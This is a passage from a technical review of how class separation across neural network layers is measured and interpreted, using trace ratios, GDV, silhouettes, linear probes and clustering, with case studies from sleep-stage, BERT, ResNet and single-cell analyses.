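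This explains even progress in the ratio of total variances (the inverse of the trace ratio), but not in fuzziness. Fuzziness counts only variation along the centre directions, and this idealised case has no such variation, so fuzziness would be 0 from the start. In their earlier draft, He and Su consider the nonlinearity crucial to their law because linear transformations leave fuzziness roughly unchanged.

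In many real networks, some layers increase class separation more than others. Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, measured the logarithm of the ratio of within-class to between-class variance in each layer while varying the network's nonlinearity and the randomness of its training. They controlled the nonlinearity with a version of ReLU that multiplies negative values by a number between 0 (ordinary ReLU) and 1 (no nonlinearity). They controlled the randomness through noisy labels and inputs, the learning rate, dropout or the batch size.

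With strong nonlinearity and little randomness, the later layers contributed most of the separation. More randomness evened out the contributions, and with weak nonlinearity and a lot of randomness, the early layers contributed most. All four sources of randomness produced this pattern on MNIST, averaged over ten runs. The researchers report the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and in convolutional networks. Test accuracy was highest when the layers contributed evenly.

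Shi and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing a network to a chain of springs joined by blocks that rub against the floor. A pull at one end of the chain stands for training, and the extension of each spring stands for the separation that one layer adds. Without friction, all the springs extend equally. Friction, which stands for the nonlinearity, absorbs some of the pull at each block, so the springs furthest from the pull, which correspond to the early layers, extend least. Each spring is then longer than the one before it by

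$$\Delta d=\frac{\mu_{\rightarrow}}{k}$$

where $\mu_{\rightarrow}$ is the friction against moving towards the pull and $k$ is the stiffness of the springs. Shaking the chain, which stands for randomness in training, helps the blocks to slip. With strong shaking the difference becomes

$$\Delta d\approx\frac{\mu_{\rightarrow}-\mu_{\leftarrow}}{2k}$$

where $\mu_{\leftarrow}$ is the friction against moving the other way. If $k=1$, $\mu_{\rightarrow}=0.1$ and $\mu_{\leftarrow}=0.2$, the difference goes from 0.1 without shaking to -0.05 with strong shaking, and the early springs become the longest. The researchers justify the higher backward friction by arguing that noise builds up from layer to layer, so the deepest layers receive the noisiest training signals.

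The analogy reproduces the measured profiles well, but it does not derive the friction from the network's weights. It also assumes that the inner layers are all of the same kind, so it does not yet apply to networks that combine different modules. The analogy implies that the shape of a profile depends on training settings as well as on the data and the architecture, so a slow start like the one on CIFAR-10 could partly reflect too little randomness in training.

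### Neural collapse

If training continues long after a network classifies every training example correctly, the last hidden layer approaches a state called neural collapse. The points of each class almost coincide with the class centre. The centres, measured from the overall mean, become equally long vectors with equal angles between them, as far apart as possible. For $K$ classes, the cosine of these angles is $-1/(K-1)$, so the angle is 180 degrees for two classes and about 96 degrees for ten. On collapsed training data, the silhouette is close to 1 and the fuzziness close to 0.

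The evidence that classes become compact in earlier layers is better than the evidence that their centres move to equal angles. He and Su credit a previous study with crucial evidence that collapse progresses through a network's inner layers, and they found that their law appears earlier in training than neural collapse. Under the law, the inner layers collapse only partially. In the 20-layer network with $\rho=0.818$, about 13% of the fuzziness remains after ten layers. But fuzziness does not measure whether the class centres have moved to equal angles.

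Neural collapse describes the training data and does not necessarily carry over to new inputs. For example, the networks that Waagen and colleagues trained on random labels separated only their training images.

### Late separation in transformers that predict the labels

In networks trained to predict the classes being measured, the classes are usually better separated near the output than at the input. This holds for the dense networks above, and Cohen and colleagues found it in AlexNet and VGG-16 using a different measure. The available evidence suggests the same for transformers, but with most of the improvement near the output.

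Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-III*, trained a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, to recognise 100 classes of photographs. They calculated the trace ratio in each of its 12 blocks. The ratio was similar in most blocks but rose sharply in the last ones, and it was much higher in block 12 than in block 11. Linear probe accuracy also rose faster from about block 10 on.

The flat part of this profile is hard to interpret because the researchers used only 1,000 validation images, or ten per class on average. With shuffled labels, the trace ratio would be about 99/900, or 0.11, so weak separation in the early blocks could be hard to distinguish from chance. The result also comes from a single model.

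TabPFN-3, the tabular-data model that Gong and colleagues studied, has a similar profile, although its weights were never trained on the labels of the tables in the study. Instead, it receives some labelled rows along with the unlabelled ones and predicts the missing labels. For each unlabelled row, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity to the mean of the labelled rows in each class. The gap between the two highest similarities indicates how clearly one class stands out as the best match.

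Across 105 data sets with more than two classes, this margin stayed small through the early and middle layers and widened most near the output. The classes were already decodable by the third of the 24 layers, where a classifier fitted to that layer alone averaged 82.2% accuracy over 72 tasks. A classifier fitted to the last layer averaged only 85.6%, so the later layers mainly moved the classes further apart and made them only slightly easier to decode.

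The trace ratio grew by a factor of 2.53 from the first layer to the last. When the researchers applied a single layer repeatedly instead of the sequence of layers, the ratio fell to 0.84 times its initial value, so depth alone does not produce the rise. The trace ratio also generally rose towards the output in four related models, but the size and timing of the rise varied.

### Mid-depth peaks

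Separation often peaks before the last layer when the labels are not what the model has to predict. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* reports that BERT, which was trained without construction labels, had its best GDV for four sentence constructions at layer 4 of 12. Even at that layer, separation was weak, with a GDV of only about -0.072 when four equally common classes could reach -0.82. The GDV became only slightly worse in later layers, so the peak was small. Silhouettes for dysarthria in the speech recognition model Whisper also peaked about midway.

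In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) provide broader evidence that intermediate layers can be more useful than the last. They tested language models of several architectures on 32 tasks that use a model's activations as a summary of a text, and intermediate layers consistently provided stronger features. They explain this as a balance between compressing the input and preserving information about it. However, these results are about task performance, which can improve without the classes becoming more compact.

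In *LAYERSCOPE*, Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) examined seven models that process video, most of them together with text. They trained linear probes on every layer to recognise actions in short videos. On one of the data sets, they also clustered the activations with k-means and measured how well the clusters matched the true labels. In six of the seven models, an intermediate layer did better than the last one on at least one task.

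The largest gain over the last layer was in Gemma 4, a model that generates text, where layer 13 matched the labels better by 0.17. A version of Qwen3-VL trained to produce embeddings (vectors that summarise an input) did best at its last layer. On average over 21 combinations of model and task, the last layer was only about 2.5 percentage points behind the best one. Part of that gap is expected by chance, because the best of many noisy scores will often beat the last one.

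These results fit the idea that separation lasts to the end when the model's output depends on the classes, and fades when the last layers serve a different task. TabPFN-3 also fits, since it outputs the label, even though its weights were never trained on those particular classes. PE-AV, which was trained to match video with sound and text, is an exception. On one data set it did best at the first of its four video layers, although its training resembles that of embedding models that peak near the end. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues warn that the models also differ in architecture and data, so the training objective may not be the cause.

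*CLUE* (2025) reports an exception in language models. It compared how activations changed during a model's successful and failed attempts at a problem. In two-dimensional plots, the two classes overlapped in the early layers, began to separate in the middle layers and formed compact groups in the last. The paper also measures the distance between the two class centres, but does not divide it by the spread within the classes. This distance can grow just because the activations grow, so it does not confirm that the groups are compact. Success may also be closely tied to the answer the model is about to give, in which case a late peak would not be an exception.

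Comparing two tasks within one model avoids differences in architecture and training. Five of the video models can match a written description to a video, which is much closer to what several of them were trained to do than recognising actions is. The final or nearly final layers did best at matching, even in models where an earlier layer was better at recognising actions. This seems to support the role of the training objective, but the matching test favours the late layers because Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues passed every layer's activations through the model's own final processing steps, which training had adapted to the last layer. A fairer test would fine-tune one of these models on the action labels and check whether the best layer for recognising actions is then closer to the output.

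## Locating the change in networks that combine convolutional, recurrent and dense modules

Networks for signals and sequences often start with convolutional layers, continue with recurrent layers and end in a dense output layer. A jump in class separation at the recurrent module does not by itself show that recurrence separates the classes, because other things change at the same place. The recurrent module may have access to neighbouring inputs, it lies closer to the output than the convolutional layers, and it usually turns a grid of activations into a single vector.

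### The sleep-stage network

Krauss and colleagues used 68 recordings with three EEG channels each, covering about 510 hours in bed in total. They placed the three channels one after another, so the network received one channel at a time and each night appeared three times. They randomly assigned 54 recordings to training and 14 to testing.

The two LSTM layers between the network's convolutional module and its softmax output are bidirectional. They are also stateful, meaning their memory carries over from one batch of inputs to the next.

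Krauss and colleagues calculated the GDV at nine points in the network. It improved only slightly through the convolutional module, then clearly at the LSTM and again at the softmax. They conclude that the convolutional layers preprocess the data, and they attribute the small early improvement to the "energy barrier" that complex data create. They also state that the LSTM makes the stages linearly separable, but they support this with a two-dimensional MDS plot rather than a linear probe, which would have tested it directly.

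### What else changes at the LSTM

The nine points are too few to locate the improvement in one layer. The only LSTM score comes from the second LSTM layer, so the improvement could have happened there or in the first. The researchers also scored only six of the nine pooling layers. If they left out the last one, the improvement could also have come partly from convolutional layers.

A bigger problem is that the MDS plots and the GDV values both come from one sample training recording. As with the networks trained on random labels, memorisation could account for good separation in the last layers. Using the 14 test recordings would have ruled this out and given 14 profiles from different people instead of one.

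Context from neighbouring epochs could also produce a large jump, because they usually belong to the same stage. Krauss and colleagues included the LSTM layers to capture temporal information from the sequence of stages. In the earlier example of a single unit with a GDV of -0.34, the means of two Gaussian classes lie two standard deviations apart. If the classes are two equally common sleep stages, the best classifier labels 84% of the epochs correctly. Each activation can be replaced with the average over five consecutive epochs, which requires neither recurrence nor training. If all five belong to the same stage and their noise is independent, the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt5$, the GDV improves to -0.68 and the accuracy rises to almost 99%. The gain would be smaller in real data, because neighbouring epochs share some of their noise and sometimes belong to different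 stages.

An untrained LSTM already does something similar. Krauss and colleagues used the Keras software library, which by default starts the gate that preserves an LSTM's memory at about 0.73, so the LSTM keeps roughly 73% of its memory at each step before any training. If each step is one epoch, this reduces independent noise about as much as averaging six epochs. Krauss and colleagues report no untrained baseline, so we can't tell how much of the jump would have appeared without training.

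The jump may also reflect a change in the form of the activations. The convolutional layers output a grid, and its score depends on how the analyst handles the positions. An LSTM squeezes its memory values into the range from -1 to 1 before passing them on. This could improve the GDV without any learning, as the logistic function did in the earlier random data sets.

Finally, the improvement at the LSTM may come from its position as the last module before the output, since classes often separate most there even in networks without recurrence. The further improvement at the softmax fits this explanation.

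Ramezani, Schilling and Krauss (2025), in *Analysis of argument structure constructions in a deep recurrent language model*, trained a network to predict the next word in 2,000 short sentences. The network has an embedding layer, which turns each word into a vector, followed by two LSTM layers and a dense softmax layer. They calculated the GDV at each layer for four sentence constructions that the network had never received as labels. The GDV was best at the second LSTM layer and slightly worse at the softmax layer. This supports the idea that the softmax layer improved the separation of sleep stages because they were the training target.

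The results from the language model's early layers need more cautious interpretation. The constructions already differed somewhat in the embedding layer, before any recurrence. Sentence length may be one reason, since Ramezani and colleagues padded every sentence to the same length and kept the number of words consistent within each construction. Their example sentences have five words for two of the constructions, and seven and eight for the others. The two five-word constructions are also the pair whose clusters stayed close together. The network could therefore separate some constructions by the amount of padding.

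### Networks with one kind of hidden layer

Convolutional layers can separate classes well without a recurrent module after them. Schilling and colleagues showed this on handwritten digits with a 15-layer network that had 20 filters per layer and no pooling. The small gains in the sleep network's convolutional module are therefore not a general property of convolution.

Schilling and colleagues also trained a network of six LSTM layers, with ten memory cells each, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Its GDV improved with depth. A stack of recurrent layers can therefore increase class separation, as can stacks of dense or convolutional layers. Comparing the two networks does not establish which kind of layer increases separation more, because one classified images into ten classes and the other classified text into two.

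The layers of a recurrent module can have different effects. *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2017) examined DeepSpeech2, a speech recogniser with convolutional layers followed by recurrent ones. The researchers trained a classifier on each layer to identify the speech sound in each short audio frame. Accuracy rose at the first convolutional layer and over the first few recurrent layers, then fell after the fifth recurrent layer. They suggest that the later layers respond more to distant parts of the recording, which help to recognise words but not individual sounds. Although the result concerns decodability, it is a good reason to score every layer of a recurrent module.

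### The visible jump and the useful module

The classes can visibly separate in one module while another contributes more to accuracy. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation and development of deep neural networks for RNA 5-Methyluridine classifications*, trained networks to predict whether the nucleotide at the centre of a 41-nucleotide stretch of RNA carries a chemical modification. Their best network had two convolutional layers, a pooling layer, a bidirectional LSTM layer and a dense layer before the output.

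They plotted six layers of this network with UMAP, using the training data. The two classes were completely mixed in the input and formed two distinct clusters only in the LSTM and dense layers. But they had to compress the convolutional outputs before plotting them, so the early and late plots are not directly comparable. The last hidden layer of their purely convolutional network also showed two clusters, so the clusters did not require an LSTM.

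The accuracy results suggest that the convolutional layers contributed more than the LSTM. Accuracy was 3.7 percentage points lower in the network without convolutional layers, but only 0.8 points lower in the network without the LSTM. The convolutional layers may have made the classes easier to separate without making them compact.

Luo, Wang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in *DLBWE-Cys* (2025), a network that predicts a chemical modification of proteins. They plotted the activations with t-SNE after each module. On the training data, slight clusters appeared after the convolutional module and clearer ones after the LSTM. The separation was weaker on the test data. Yet networks with only convolutional layers or only LSTM layers were almost equally accurate, and combining the two types of layer added less than one point.

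The table compares the accuracies and includes those of a network trained to detect faults in machine bearings from vibrations (Mitta and Nedunchezhian, 2026, *Physics-guided multi-view hybrid depth-wise separable convolution and temporal LSTM network*).

| Task | Convolutional only | LSTM only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA modification | 91.6% | 88.6% | 92.3% |
| Protein modification | 73.5% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
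| Bearing faults | 94.9% | Not tested | 96.0% |

These comparisons are not perfectly controlled. Yu and colleagues chose the filter sizes and number of units separately for each design. In the bearing network, removing the LSTM increased the number of adjustable weights by 32%, because the convolutional output then fed a large dense layer. The accuracies also do not measure separation in the hidden layers, so they cannot replace a separation score taken before and after each module.

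### Scoring one module before and after

*GCTRNet* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026), an electrocardiogram (ECG) study, comes closer to the necessary comparison. Its network detects premature ventricular contractions, a type of early heartbeat, in two-second segments of ECG. Convolutional layers feed a bidirectional LSTM, followed by a small refinement module that averages the LSTM's states over the two seconds, adds part of that average to every state, and then normalises each state.

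They averaged the states over time before and after the refinement module, which gave 256 numbers per heartbeat at each point. They then scored 13,300 heartbeats from seven test recordings, none from people in the training set. Both scores improved, whichever way they scaled the activations.

| Scaling | Silhouette before | Silhouette after | Davies–Bouldin before | Davies–Bouldin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
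| None | 0.430 | 0.473 | 0.793 | 0.695 |
| Each vector to length 1 | 0.423 | 0.526 | 0.744 | 0.680 |
| Each unit standardised | 0.321 | 0.526 | 1.168 | 0.740 |

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the scaling. The silhouette rose by 0.04 without scaling and by 0.21 with standardised units. The distance between the class centres alone would have been much more misleading. It grew 5.5-fold on the unscaled activations, but the spread within the classes grew 4.8-fold, so their ratio rose by only 14%.

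The scores do not show which part of the module caused the improvement. The final normalisation alone could have made the classes more compact. Shi, Yang and Chen trained a version with only this normalisation, but they compared its accuracy with the full module's, not its separation. The full module was more accurate on average over three random seeds, but not with every seed, and they call the contribution of the added context seed-dependent. The separation scores come from one seed. With that seed, the network detected 96.8% of the premature beats, compared with an average of 94.4%.

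Even a reliable gain in class separation across the refinement module would not show that the module is necessary. The LSTM before it is trained with the module in place, so it can learn to separate the classes only partly, with the module doing the rest. In a network trained without the module, the LSTM might learn to separate them better. The score before the module therefore doesn't predict how well that network would do.

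A purely convolutional network with almost ten times as many weights did better on the same test recordings than the network with the LSTM and refinement module. Its F1 score, which combines missed beats and false alarms, averaged 99.1%, against 96.9% for the other network. On a second database, however, it scored 11.1%, against 61.9% for the other network, with one seed each. Whether a replacement is as good can therefore depend on the test data.

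### Crediting a change to a module

To credit a change to a module, an experimenter first measures the module's gain, the improvement in separation score from its input to its output. The experimenter then changes one possible cause at a time and remeasures the gain. The results for the LSTM module in the sleep network would mean the following.

| Test | If the gain remains | If the gain disappears |
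|---|---|---|
| Average the convolutional output over positions before scoring it | The LSTM does more than discard position | The LSTM mainly discards position |
| Surround each epoch with epochs from random stages | The gain comes from the epoch itself | The gain depends on neighbouring epochs |
| Replace the LSTM with a convolution over the same epochs | Recurrence is not necessary | The recurrent computation probably matters |
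| Add a dense hidden layer after the LSTM and retrain | Being last before the output does not explain the gain | If the gain moves to the new layer, position explains it |
| Put an untrained LSTM on the trained convolutional module | Architecture and context are enough | The gain requires training |

A gain can also shrink without disappearing, in which case more than one explanation is partly right.

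#### The same inputs and pooling

Both scores should be computed on the same held-out people, and both layers' outputs should be reduced to one vector per epoch in the same way. In the sleep network, that would mean averaging the last convolutional layer's output over the positions within an epoch and taking the LSTM state for that epoch, or the average of its states if the LSTM takes several steps per epoch. The two layers may still differ in width, so it helps to report each score relative to its shuffled-label baseline.

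#### Changing the context

The simplest way to check the role of context is to average the convolutional activations over neighbouring epochs and score the result, which requires no change to the network. If this moving average scores as well as the LSTM, context is enough to explain the gain.

To test what information the trained LSTM uses from neighbouring epochs, one can keep the epoch of interest in place and replace its neighbours with epochs from elsewhere in the same night. This is best done twice, once with neighbours from random stages and once with neighbours from the same stages as the originals. If the gain disappears only with random stages, the LSTM is using the stages of the neighbouring epochs. If it disappears in both cases, the LSTM may depend on finer details of the sequence, or it may fail because such abrupt changes never occurred in training. Retraining the network on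 rearranged sequences would help distinguish between these two explanations.

Shortening the sequence creates a similar problem because it changes more than the available information. A network can learn to answer after a fixed number of steps, as the digit network of Horoi and colleagues did. With up to 500 blank rows added after the full image, its accuracy rose and fell in a recurring pattern. It is safer to train a separate network for each length of context, for example one, three and nine epochs. The one-epoch network's memory must start empty for each epoch, or information from earlier epochs will still get in.

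The recurrent layers in the RNA, ECG and bearing networks process only the positions within one input, so they have no neighbouring inputs to remove. One can instead shuffle the positions in the convolutional module's output before passing it to the recurrent module. If the gain remains, the recurrent layer is probably combining the positions without relying much on their order.

#### Replacing the module

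A fair replacement for the LSTM has the same output width, a similar number of weights and access to the same epochs. A dense layer that receives only the current epoch would remove context as well as recurrence, so a lower score would not show which of the two mattered.

Training only the replacement, with the trained convolutional module frozen, shows whether another kind of layer can make the same improvement from the same activations. The replacement may be at a disadvantage, however, because the convolutional module learned to work with an LSTM. Retraining the whole network shows whether a network without recurrence can separate the classes equally well. The convolutional module may then do some of the separating that the LSTM did, so the comparison should include the final scores as well as the gains.

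Comparison with a feedforward network can also show that a property of a recurrent network does not come from recurrence. In the recurrent image networks of Thorat and colleagues, images that were still misclassified lay closer to the boundary between classes, which made them easier to correct at later steps. The researchers concluded that this arrangement does not depend on recurrence, although they had suspected that it might. Their evidence was that the lengths of the activation vectors in two purely feedforward networks also predicted how quickly the recurrent network would classify each image correctly.

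#### Repeating over seeds

Each version of the network should be trained from several seeds, and the gain calculated separately for each. The bearing network shows how uncertain a small difference can be even with five seeds. Its average accuracy was 1.1 percentage points higher with the LSTM than without, and the standard deviation was 0.8 points in both cases. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

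$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8^2}{5}+\frac{0.8^2}{5}}\approx0.5$$

The difference is about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The same calculation works for separation gains. If the gain with the LSTM exceeds the gain with the replacement by several standard errors, and the replacement had the same context and position, the recurrent computation is the most likely cause of the difference.

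## Why cluster scores and trained classifiers can disagree

Separation scores and trained classifiers often disagree because they assume different things about the shape of a class. A module can make classes easier to tell apart without making them compact, as the convolutional layers of the RNA network may have done. A classifier trained on the module's activations can detect this improvement, but a separation score can miss it.

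### Linear probes and nearest neighbours

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer. For the activations $h$ of one input, the probe calculates

$$\hat y=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

where the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ are the only trained numbers. Each class gets a weighted sum of the units, and the class with the largest sum wins. The boundary between any two classes is therefore flat. A linear probe doesn't require a class to be compact or round, only that flat boundaries can divide it from the others.

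In ResNet-50, linear probes on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of the ImageNet validation images. The error was 94% after the first block and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every block in between. The later layers can't contain more information about the label than the pixels do, but a linear classifier can extract that information more easily from the later layers.

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the most common label among the $k$ closest labelled points. With $k=1$, its accuracy is the separation index. The classifier can handle classes of any shape, including curved or split into several pieces, as long as nearby inputs share a label. But it weights every unit equally, so noise units can cause errors, whereas a linear probe can learn to give those units little or no weight.

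How closely nearest-neighbour classifiers and linear probes agree varies between studies. *Less Is More* (2026) found that they largely agreed on which satellite images were best for training an image network. In *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* (2025), nearest-neighbour classifiers scored low compared with linear probes on the same language model.

### Does a probe distort the network?

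Alain and Bengio, who compare probes to thermometers, block the training signal between the added classifier, or probe, and the network, so the network's weights stay the same. One can even save the activations to a file and train the probe without loading the network. The objection by Schilling and colleagues that an added classifier distorts the network would be correct if training the classifier also changed the layers below it.

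The probe is itself trained, so its accuracy depends on how it was trained. In *Before the Choice* (2026), one probe measure rose from 0.39 to 0.75 as the training set grew from about 218 to 852 examples. A low accuracy can therefore mean the probe had too little data. The GDV avoids this problem, but it weights all units equally, which is also a choice.

In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measure linear separability without a conventional probe. They take the difference between every point of one class and every point of the other, then look for the direction along which the largest share of these differences has the same sign. The share is 1 if a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly. But searching for the best direction fits the labels, so this measure also has a trained part.

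They also wrongly state that the best linear accuracy is never lower than this share. For two large Gaussian classes whose means are one standard deviation apart on a single unit, the share is 76% and the best linear accuracy is 69%.

### A class in two groups

Suppose a layer has one unit, which outputs 0, 1, 9 and 10 for the four inputs in class A and 4.5, 5 and 5.5 for the three in class B. Class A forms two groups with class B between them. As before, $a$ is a point's mean distance to its own class and $b$ is its mean distance to the other class.

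| Point | Class | $a$ | $b$ | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 6.67 | 5 | -0.25 |
| 1 | A | 6 | 4 | -0.33 |
| 4.5 | B | 0.75 | 4.5 | 0.83 |
| 5 | B | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.89 |
| 5.5 | B | 0.75 | 4.5 | 0.83 |
| 9 | A | 6 | 4 | -0.33 |
| 10 | A | 6.67 | 5 | -0.25 |

Every point in class A has a negative silhouette because half of its class is on the far side of class B. The mean silhouette over all points is 0.20, or 0.28 if both classes count equally. The trace ratio is 0 because both class centres are at 5. But each point's nearest neighbour belongs to its own class, so the separation index is 1.

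A linear probe also does badly here. With one unit as input, it can only place a single threshold, and the best threshold classifies five of the seven points correctly. Only a nonlinear classifier can decode the classes.

Adding another layer can make the classes linearly separable. Suppose the next layer has two ReLU units, which calculate $x-5$ and $5-x$ and replace negative results with 0. The sum of their outputs is at least 4 for every point in class A and at most 0.5 for every point in class B, so a linear probe now classifies all seven correctly. The mean silhouette rises only to 0.34, and the mean for class A is still slightly negative, at -0.06, because its two groups remain far apart. Someone who saw only the silhouettes would conclude that the layer had not separated class A from class B.

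### Verbs in BERT

*Probing Internal Representations of Multi-Word Verbs in Large Language Models* (Kissane, Schilling and Krauss, 2025) applied both cluster scores and trained classifiers to BERT. The two classes were phrasal verbs, such as "give up", and prepositional verbs, such as "look at". The particle of a phrasal verb can often move behind the object ("turn the light off"), but a preposition cannot ("look the painting at").

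They recorded activations from BERT's input layer and its 12 later layers, either for the verb alone or averaged over all the words in the sentence. They then trained two kinds of linear classifier, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), on 3,990 sentences and tested them on 1,145 others.

| Activations | Classifier | Input layer | Best layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
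| Verb | Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.99 (layer 6) | Slightly below the best |
| Verb | Linear SVM | 0.63 | 0.99 (layer 8) | Slightly below the best |
| Sentence | Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.85 (layers 6 and 7) | 0.69 |
| Sentence | Linear SVM | 0.77 | 0.84 (layer 6) | 0.66 |

The GDV for the verb activations was 0.00 in the input layer, and its best values were only -0.049 in layer 3 and -0.048 in layer 4. In those two layers, both classifiers scored 0.84 or less, well below their peak.

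Kissane and colleagues found no significant correlation between GDV and accuracy across layers. A more negative GDV is better, so the correlation should be negative if the two measures agree. It was 0.32 and 0.26 for the verb activations, and -0.44 and -0.52 for the sentence activations. With only 13 layers, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 to be significant, so the two measures may well agree to some extent on sentences.

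Both of the paper's classifiers are linear, so an accuracy of 0.99 means that a flat boundary separates almost all the test sentences. The paper suggests that the verb types may be "non-linearly separable" because the GDV was weak and the classifiers did well, but this wrongly treats the GDV as a measure of linear separability. *HiProbe-VAD* (2025), a study of unusual events in videos, makes the same assumption about the silhouette.

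A linear classifier can be nearly perfect even when the GDV is as weak as -0.049, because it can combine many weakly informative units. If the two class means differ by the same amount on every unit, this GDV corresponds to a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations per unit. If the noise is also independent across units, 73 units, less than a tenth of a BERT layer, would be enough for 99% accuracy.

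The 1,145 test sentences contain only nine different verbs, and 16% of the sentences use "carry on", so an improvement in accuracy from 0.87 to 0.99 could come from one or two verbs. But none of the nine verbs occurs in the training sentences, so the classifiers could not succeed just by memorising whole verbs.

The disagreement can vary within BERT. In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, linear probes could identify the four sentence constructions from all the main words after layer 2, slightly before the classes were most compact, as measured by the GDV.

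### Clusters that appear late

Image networks show the same order more clearly. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* compares linear probes with density-peak clustering, which groups points into dense regions separated by sparser ones. The clustering uses no labels. The resulting clusters are then compared with the true classes using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Unlike the silhouette, density-peak clustering doesn't favour round groups.

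The data were 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes. In ResNet152, a residual network with 152 layers, probe accuracy rose almost linearly with depth and peaked at the end, but the clusters matched the classes only in the last few layers. A third measure, the average share of a photograph's 30 nearest neighbours that belong to its class, improved slightly earlier than the clusters did.

| Layer | 145 | 148 | 151 | Output |
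|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of the same class | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.83 |
| ARI of the clusters | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

iGPT, an image generator trained without labels, shows an even larger gap. At layer 20, about 35% of a photograph's nearest neighbours belonged to its class, compared with about 0.3% by chance, but the ARI was essentially 0 in every layer. Similar photographs lay close together, with no empty space between classes.

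The probe and the clusters are informative at different depths. Through most of ResNet152, the ARI is near 0 while probe accuracy rises steadily. On the easier task of telling animals from objects, probe accuracy levels off around layer 124, so it no longer shows differences between later layers. The clusters continue to change in those layers as the network divides the two large groups into individual classes.

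Cluster scores and classifier accuracies can differ greatly and still be highest at the same layer. Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, trained six image networks on 15 classes and tested how well their layers separated five new ones, using k-means clustering, nearest neighbours and linear probes. In one network, Swin, the best k-means clusters scored 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best probe was 67% accurate. In most cases, though, all three methods gave their best result at the same layer.

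The measures can also agree on which classes are hard to separate. Sadough, Hens and colleagues (2026), in *TRIPROBE*, scored muscle recordings of people making the gestures rock, paper and scissors. Fisher's discriminant ratio, applied to the most useful single feature, and the errors of trained classifiers both identified paper and scissors as the hardest pair. (The paper calls its scores "probes", although Fisher's ratio involves no classifier.)

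Cluster scores and trained classifiers can favour different layers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared true and false answers in three language models on four data sets. On the three data sets made of natural text, linear probes did best in the middle or later layers. Aiersilan also scored each layer by dividing the distance between the class centres by the spread within the classes. In six of the twelve combinations of model and data set, this ratio was highest at block 0, before any processing, where the activations depend only on the last token of the answer and not on the question. Aiersilan attributes these early peaks to word choice.

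### The critique from single-cell biology

Biologists have used silhouettes with known labels for years, and some of the problems they have had also apply to hidden layers. In single-cell studies, each point is a cell, described by the activity of its genes. Data from different laboratories contain technical differences called batch effects. Software therefore computes new coordinates for the cells, called an embedding, which should mix the laboratories while keeping the cell types apart. Researchers judge an embedding by its silhouette, which should be high when the labels are cell types and close to 0 when they are laboratories or samples.

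Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, argue that neither use is reliable. They constructed three embeddings that each clearly separated two cell types but differed in cluster shape and distance. The silhouette scores were 0.54, 0.72 and 0.86 on the usual scale from -1 to 1, although all three embeddings were equally valid biologically.

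Three very different arrangements also had the same silhouette, 0.30. One had strong batch effects, one had similar cell types and one had an unusual shape. Groups defined by labels can have shapes that a clustering algorithm would never produce. For example, a batch effect can split a cell type in two.

A third problem is that the silhouette score compares each point only with the nearest other group. Suppose cells from samples 1 and 2 overlap, cells from samples 3 and 4 overlap, and the two pairs are far apart. Every cell then has a silhouette near 0, which looks like perfect mixing. In one simulation, the mixing score was 0.98 out of 1 both with strong batch effects and with none.

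The problems also appeared in real data, but not in every dataset. On bone marrow cells from two sites, the cell-type silhouette gave nearly the same score to uncorrected and poorly corrected data, and the sample silhouette gave worse embeddings higher scores. On a breast cell atlas with well-separated cell types and small batch effects, the cell-type silhouette ranked the embeddings correctly.

For cell types, Rautenstrauch and Ohler recommend clustering the cells without labels and comparing the clusters with the true types, using the ARI or normalised mutual information, a related measure of agreement. For batch effects, they recommend measuring how well the samples mix in each cell's neighbourhood, separately for each cell type. They also propose a modified silhouette that uses cosine distance and replaces the distance to the nearest other group with the mean distance to the cells of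 all other groups.

The first two problems also apply fully to hidden activations, because a depth profile also compares different embeddings of the same points. A rise in the silhouette from one layer to the next may reflect only a change in shape, and two layers with the same score can arrange the points very differently.

For layers, the nearest-group problem takes a different form. A layer that has learned a coarse division can get the same silhouette as one that has learned nothing. ResNet152, for example, separates animals from objects around layer 97, long before it separates the individual classes. If four equal classes form two mixed pairs, with points 1 apart within a pair and 5 apart between pairs, the ordinary silhouette is 0. The modified version averages over the other three classes, so $b$ is $(1+5+5)/3=3.67$ and the silhouette is 0.73. But this higher value doesn't show that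 each pair is completely mixed, so for layers the modified version is better used alongside the ordinary silhouette than in place of it.

The batch problem matters mainly when an analyst uses each person's identity as the label to check whether a layer mixes people together. The silhouette score can be near 0 even when the sleepers form several distinct groups.

The recommended alternatives also need care. Rautenstrauch and Ohler ran the clustering at many levels of detail and kept the clustering that agreed best with the labels. The best of many attempts will look better than chance, so an analyst who does this for each layer should repeat the whole search with shuffled labels.

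### When probes fit noise

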